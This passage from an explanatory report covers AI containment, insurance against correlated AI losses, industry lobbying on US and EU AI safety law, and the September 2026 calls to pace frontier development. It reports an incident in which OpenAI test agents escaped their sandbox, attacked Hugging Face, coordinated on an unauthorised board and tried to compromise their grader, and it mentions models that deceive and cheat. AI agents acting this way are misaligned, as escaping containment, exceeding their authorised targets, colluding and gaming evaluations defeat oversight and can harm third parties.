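Containment may also get harder as models improve, since a model that can find flaws in every major operating system might find one in the system containing it. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment and wants the industry to agree on standards, but he doesn't say who should write or enforce them. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the essay announced no Microsoft product, policy or timetable, so publishing it committed the company to very little. Microsoft also sells AI models and infrastructure to other companies, as NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* mentions, so advice to use several models inside carefully built controls is good for its business, though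 that doesn't make the advice bad.

If many deployers followed it, they would reduce one part of catastrophic risk, the chance that agents with access to important systems do serious damage before anyone stops them. They would still have no influence over what happens inside an AI developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI itself, so no customer's emergency shutdown could have stopped them.

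### Why insurers fear a shared fault

Companies can also buy insurance against the losses they fail to prevent. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover an AI mistake by accident. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it means they have taken on a risk without charging for it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

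Insurers don't mind a large loss if they can predict roughly how often one will happen. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said they could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that a fault in a widely used model is worse for them because the claims all arrive together.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover for AI mistakes, and each has a 1% chance of making a full claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the companies' mistakes are unrelated, the total will rarely be far from that. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three claims, and there would be more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. A premium of $15,000 per company and a modest reserve would be enough.

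Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a fault that affects them all. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it has to keep $1 billion available. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect $80 million on top of the $10 million in expected claims. Each company would pay about $90,000 to cover an average loss of $10,000, and most would probably decline.

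The insurer can't easily discover the right price by waiting, either. If the true annual risk were 3% rather than 1%, an insurer of unrelated mistakes would soon notice, because it would receive about 30 claims a year instead of ten. An insurer of companies that share a model would probably receive no claims for ten years, since the chance of that is 74% if the annual risk is 3% (0.97¹⁰) and 90% if it is 1% (0.99¹⁰). By then the companies would have replaced the model many times.

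Real losses fall somewhere between these two cases, since companies use several models in different ways, but a few developers supply most of the market. Even one company's mistakes can multiply. National Law Review's *Client Alert* points out that a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one.

### Exclusions, limits and conditions

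Many insurers have responded by asking state regulators to let them exclude AI from coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had produced a much broader one in 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) describes all four.

| Exclusion | Kind of policy | What it removes |
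|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Physical injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, if generative AI caused them |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only harms such as defamation |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Physical injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims from almost any use or development of AI |

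It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. One of the people who wrote the ISO exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. Filings with regulators overstate the number, because an insurer may file an exclusion just to have the option of using it. AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and it told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to apply the exclusions immediately. Still, generative AI was a leading subject among more than 40,000 policy forms that insurers filed between January and late April, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread through directors' and professional liability insurance.

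Competition may slow insurers' efforts to exclude AI from their policies. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes. It said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is to be expected, but it can also take a lot of business away from insurers.

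A few insurers do sell cover for AI, with limits and conditions. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. In the example above, a cap of $50,000 per company would cut the insurer's worst year from $1 billion to $50 million. Some claims exceed these limits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary included a made-up lawsuit against it. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, is quoted in Hindustan Times as saying that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

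Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a client's models for weaknesses before agreeing to cover them, and checks the client's risk management against international standards. It refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis and mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). The insurer's testing amounts to an outside audit by a company that loses money if it is too lenient.

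The AI insurance market may become more useful. The law firm Fenwick describes a similar sequence with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered implicitly, then excluded, and later covered under separate policies. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, projects that companies worldwide could be paying up to $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums by 2032.

### Who ends up paying

Shifting a loss to another party can prevent harm if that party can address the cause. A contract that makes the developer pay for losses caused by a faulty model gives the developer a reason to find the fault. An insurance exclusion returns the loss to the deployer, which usually can't inspect the model but can decide how much authority to give it. For example, a bank that learns its insurance no longer covers AI agents might keep a human in charge of large payments.

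This works much less well for catastrophic risk. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether the harm comes to $50 million or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Its tests will concentrate on the common errors, such as invented facts, that lead to most claims. Beyond the limit, the developer or deployer pays until it runs out of money, and the victims bear the rest. CBS News reported that Anthropic warned its investors about this gap in cover.

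Insurance could still influence the people who run developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some cases refuse to cover directors personally because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under a voluntary industry agreement. Directors who expected to pay personally would have a strong reason to act on such a report. They would also have a reason to prefer that staff not write one, although the duty of oversight requires roughly the opposite.

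Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses. Such a guarantee would help victims, who might otherwise receive nothing. But taxpayers would pay for the worst accidents, while developers would keep the profits when none occurred. Developers would therefore have less incentive to prevent these accidents, unless the government attached its own safety conditions.

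## Business lobbying on AI safety law

Companies that buy or insure AI mostly work within existing law. Companies and trade associations that lobby try to influence the law itself, by paying people to persuade lawmakers and officials to pass, change or drop a rule. A company can lobby for weaker or stronger safety rules, so observers can learn little from its spending unless they also know what it asked for.

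### Four positions on AI law

Business leaders who oppose a particular AI bill may want different things. In September 2026, when several developers' chief executives were calling for a slowdown, Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied that "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He thought market forces already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

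Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that developers already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm and so have an incentive to train them safely. He was not rejecting a specific bill, so Meta might still accept some legislation.

Many trade associations want one national rule that overrides state rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. This position doesn't settle how strict the national rule should be. If Congress banned state AI laws and passed nothing to replace them, the result would be close to what Huang wants, but a strict national law could require more than any state does.

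Other companies ask for binding safety duties. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for government regulation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants mandatory national requirements for testing, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. OpenAI broadly wants both binding duties and a single national rule. Companies that support a federal AI law may therefore disagree about almost everything in it.

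### California and New York

The first big contests took place in the states. Three bills targeted developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level only very large training runs reach.

| Bill | Further threshold | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Model cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
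| SB 53, California | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes and got several of them. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk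 supported the bill even though it would have covered his own AI company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and might give the public a false sense of security.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, followed it with a milder bill, SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European schemes. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

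New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, while investors in the industry later campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill.

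In both states, large developers ended up with duties to disclose but avoided duties that would have let the state stop or penalise a dangerous release. It is hard to know how much lobbying contributed to this, since both governors had their own doubts.

### The fight over pre-emption

The industry's first attempt to override state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Supporters of federal pre-emption failed again when they attached it to other legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

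President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had not finished its list of onerous laws (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

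Legal and political pressure did more to curb state AI laws than the order itself. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. It cleared a committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

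In Congress, supporters of pre-emption began to offer safety rules in exchange for it. The policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht had already urged safety advocates in October 2025 to accept broad pre-emption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that this would betray the advocates' allies, such as child safety campaigners, and that the advocates should accept pre-emption only on the same narrow subjects as the federal rules.

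Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that was closer to the broad version. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

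A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze. Fiefia later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The sponsors narrowed the freeze before introducing the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The change won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's office said the act would still displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

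OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), citing Politico, reports that this was the first time the company had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

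Senators were meanwhile discussing a different law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also considered limiting state enforcement and giving federal courts a role in blocking the release of unsafe models (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). OpenAI was the most supportive company. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

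The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). On the same day Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Huang, who opposes new laws, and Amodei, who supports them, could therefore both sign it without changing their positions.

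The November elections strengthened the states' side by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one (floor pre-emption). Her version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A floor would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act wherever they were stricter, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the main thing CCIA wants to end.

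Not every business group wanted lighter rules. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, asked the new Congress for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The power to halt deployment goes further than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

### European executives ask for a delay

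The EU's AI Act was already law, so companies lobbied over its timing. The Act regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and separately imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control.

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the European Commission to pause both sets of rules for two years. Most ran companies that deploy AI, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, but the AI developer Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML also took part. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other rules, and that Europe would fall behind in AI.

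The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. The executives had won its support for much of the delay they wanted in rules on ordinary business uses, but not for a delay in the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk. The high-risk rules probably mattered more to most signatories, since a bank that screens loan applications with AI has to comply with them even if it never trains a model.

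Large American developers also split in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must register and report their spending every quarter. Anthropic first registered in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz also registered for the first time and spent $120,000. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million.

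These three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia reported under a definition from tax law while the two developers used the one in lobbying law. The figures in the companies' own filings are safer to quote, though they don't allow an exact comparison between Nvidia and the others.

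Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million of the $20 million that 11 large technology companies spent in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count by the reform group Issue One (Fortune, 2026). Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026)). Their clients include many companies that use AI in their business. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The organisations lobbying in 2023 already included Coca-Cola, Nike and the main American sports leagues.

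These totals include lobbying on subjects other than safety law. Companies report which subjects and bills they discussed, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covers children's online safety, chip exports, electricity bills near data centres and an order renaming AI "super intelligence". OpenAI's includes security tests for its best models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

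### Campaign money on both sides

Election spending is easier to interpret because the committees state their aims. Two networks of super PACs dominated the argument over AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums for campaigning but may not give money to candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
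| Aim | A single, lighter national framework | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the other numbers from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A CNBC count of official filings up to 20 October found lower totals of about $34 million spent by Leading the Future and $39 million by groups that favour stronger safeguards (UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). On either count, the side asking for stricter rules spent at least as much as its opponents, contrary to a common impression that all the money opposes regulation.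 However, Meta separately planned to put $65 million into state-level contests (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's original AI law.

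The most direct clash came in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and the Anthropic-backed network spent about $15 million to support him. He lost by 39% to 35% despite the higher spending on his side, so money alone didn't decide the race, but other legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI safety law can attract $8 million of opposition. Voters were not necessarily judging his law. The Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI.

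### Public statements and lobbying positions

OpenAI has been the least consistent of the leading developers on regulation. Sam Altman asked governments to regulate AI in 2015, and in May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill required no licence. By September 2026 it was supporting mandatory audits in Congress and a California bill to accredit outside evaluators. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against an author of a law OpenAI had welcomed. He withdrew a further $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

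Anthropic's lobbying fits its public warnings better. The company endorsed SB 53 and funded a campaign network that favours stricter oversight. It was more cautious about SB 1047, asking for weaker enforcement before harm had occurred and then stopping short of a full endorsement. Some of its lobbying serves both its principles and its commercial interests. Controls on chip exports, one of its main lobbying subjects, might keep dangerous abilities from hostile governments and would certainly hold back its Chinese competitors.

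Nvidia, by contrast, has consistently opposed regulation, with Huang speaking against new AI laws in public and the company lobbying for fewer limits on what it may sell. Lau and colleagues recount that after months of lobbying by Huang, the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, and it spent roughly the same amount in the first nine months of 2026.

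### Cost, fragmentation and China

Opponents of state AI laws often begin with how many there are. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 of them, about one in nine, became law. He also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. So 94% of the figure depends on CCIA's own guess about how much state laws slow adoption, and very little of it measures compliance costs.

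The argument about fragmentation is stronger where laws truly conflict. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter rule. The differences between California's and New York's frontier safety laws are more manageable. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and usually California's 15-day deadline. It would still have to track two definitions and deal with two agencies, and complying with twenty such laws would be a real nuisance.

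Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that slow American developers, because Chinese competitors might catch up. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time but doesn't delay a model, whereas a government power to block releases could delay one for months. The argument is therefore much stronger against the Senate's proposal than against SB 53. Rules that make developers protect their models from theft could help the United States keep its lead.

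Supporters of binding duties argue that developers wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Zuckerberg is right that liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and legislators can impose it without knowing which precautions work. But a developer can't pay more in damages than it has, courts act only after the harm is done, and victims would have to prove which model caused it.

Existing liability is not secure either. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers when other people use their products unlawfully (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). The clearest example would be a terrorist using a model to build a weapon. A company that relies on liability as the alternative to regulation ought to oppose that provision.

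### Do large developers want rules that burden small ones?

Some critics think developers ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this charge against the companies that signed the White House accord. It argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, these companies would have little to change because they already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, while smaller developers would have to build all of this from nothing. It adds that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the developers' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors.

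The economic reasoning is sound within limits. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company taking in $500 million, but 0.03% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

Thresholds address much of the objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have no duties under the RAISE Act and only lighter ones under SB 53, even if it trained a very large model. The FRONTIER Act also has tiers, and its sponsors stress that they want to spare small developers (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The burden would fall hardest on companies just above the thresholds, which may be the only realistic challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

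The history of lobbying also fits the capture theory badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, although they could afford to comply more easily than anyone else. Nvidia still opposes new rules. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the theory better because the firm invests in many AI start-ups, but it also has money in large AI companies that would face the rules.

A developer could sincerely want safety rules and also expect to benefit from them, so its motives may matter less than the details it lobbies for. A developer trying to shut out rivals would want low thresholds, expensive licences and standards modelled on its own procedures. The state laws that Anthropic and OpenAI have welcomed have high thresholds and require no licence. The standards deserve closer scrutiny, because the companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to write them, and smaller developers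 did not sign it.

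## The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Most AI safety bills deal with what developers must disclose and who may inspect them. In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers raised the bigger question of whether the whole industry, including their own companies, should deliberately slow the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. They called this pacing. Actually slowing down would burden a developer far more than publishing a safety plan does.

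### The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the legal side of a slowdown, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. They apparently expected to find some of the test's answers at Hugging Face, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

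Although the damage was small and the exercise consisted of breaking into software, people were alarmed that the agents had attacked a target nobody gave them and had worked together to do it.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. It also slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model. If that was GPT-6 Astra, the halt was short. Asianet Newsable's *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips* mentions that investors in software companies already feared the model in early September.

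Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that same month. One of his reasons was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. This is testimony about what AI researchers think and adds no new technical evidence that they are right. Still, Coxon gave up his job, a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement, and Evan Hubinger's public agreement made him harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

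OpenAI, Dario Amodei's main rival, had also begun to discuss slowing down before he published his essay. Huamani reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote a few days earlier that the company would promote international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible cost at hundreds of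 billions of dollars. This is one man's forecast, which can be checked by September 2027.

Amodei defined a slowdown as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thinks the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. A supporter of the 2023 letter could answer that governments would also have had uses for the time, such as writing laws and training inspectors, which don't require a model that can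 hack.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. The other two steps partly depend on it, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can verify it.

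In the second step, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. According to Holland & Knight, they could agree on a checkpoint, such as a certain success rate at breaking into software without human help. A model that reached it would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Developers could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thought regulation would work best, because it also binds companies that don't want to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

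In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop companies there from stealing American models or copying them through distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). A large American lead would give American developers room to slow down, but the measures that preserve the lead also give China a reason to distrust an offer of an understanding. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a club with "membership rules" written before anyone had announced the guest list. TimesLIVE reported that Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might not be advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American ones report, and argued that they should keep building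 more powerful models.

### Support, and how far it went

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei on the day the essay appeared, but they did not all mean the same thing by a slowdown.

Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. He promised to give evaluators employee-like access and to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's models. He expected progress to remain rapid but wanted it to be "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take significant time and money. Under this approach, safety work slows developers down, and nobody sets a limit on speed. The position is reasonable, but outsiders can't observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so they can't easily tell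 whether Altman has kept his word.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead choose not to release new abilities to the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who want to misuse a model, but it would do very little about either of the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Musk had made a more practical proposal that summer, that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models. He reasoned that rivals have the expertise to find problems and a motive to report them.

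Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, to write tests for abilities relevant to national security. He expected the industry would have to pay for it, since it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. In August, Google had moved Hassabis from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind and made him chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His endorsement carried scientific weight, but he no longer ran DeepMind, the laboratory that would have to slow down.

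Microsoft's executives agreed with parts of the plan. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to leaving the effort to a handful of companies and wanted academics, other industries and other countries involved. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of developing AI safely, then turned to how Anthropic trains Claude. He thinks that training a model on ideas about its own consciousness and welfare could make it impossible to control, and if he is right, slowing down would not by itself correct that serious mistake.

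### Objections from other companies

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that developers already had enough incentive to be careful and that each could slow down by itself if it needed to. OpenAI showed in July that a developer can slow down alone. The claim about incentives is weaker, because a developer that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

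Jensen Huang of Nvidia also wanted each company to set its own pace, and to release a product only when confident that the market would appreciate it. He told CBS that existing laws on cybersecurity and damages should apply first, and warned against letting a "doomsday narrative" excuse companies from them. This is a fair objection to any deal that replaces liability with promises, though Amodei's three steps don't propose one. Huang also put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at 0%. Few people who study AI risk would expect to defend so exact a number, and Nvidia would lose sales if developers bought fewer chips.

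Smaller competitors suspected the plan was self-interested. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called it the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. He argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Others read the essay as marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale.

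George Kurtz, who runs the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, argued that frontier developers would keep advancing whatever any one of them did, and that his industry's job was to make that development safer rather than slower. According to Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026), Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks linked investors' interest in companies like his to growing public awareness of what attackers could do with AI. Both men's companies sell protection against the attacks that Amodei described, so they could expect more business whether or not the developers slowed down.

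The Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE quotes ten business figures on the dispute, all from technology. It includes no head of a bank, retailer or manufacturer, and nobody from a European-owned company. This may reflect whom the reporters asked, so it doesn't prove that everyone else kept quiet. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, asked Congress after the November elections to give the government power to halt the deployment of dangerous models. But companies that deploy AI depend less on progress at the frontier, so they had less reason to speak, and some would have welcomed the extra time to adapt.

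### The market on 14 September

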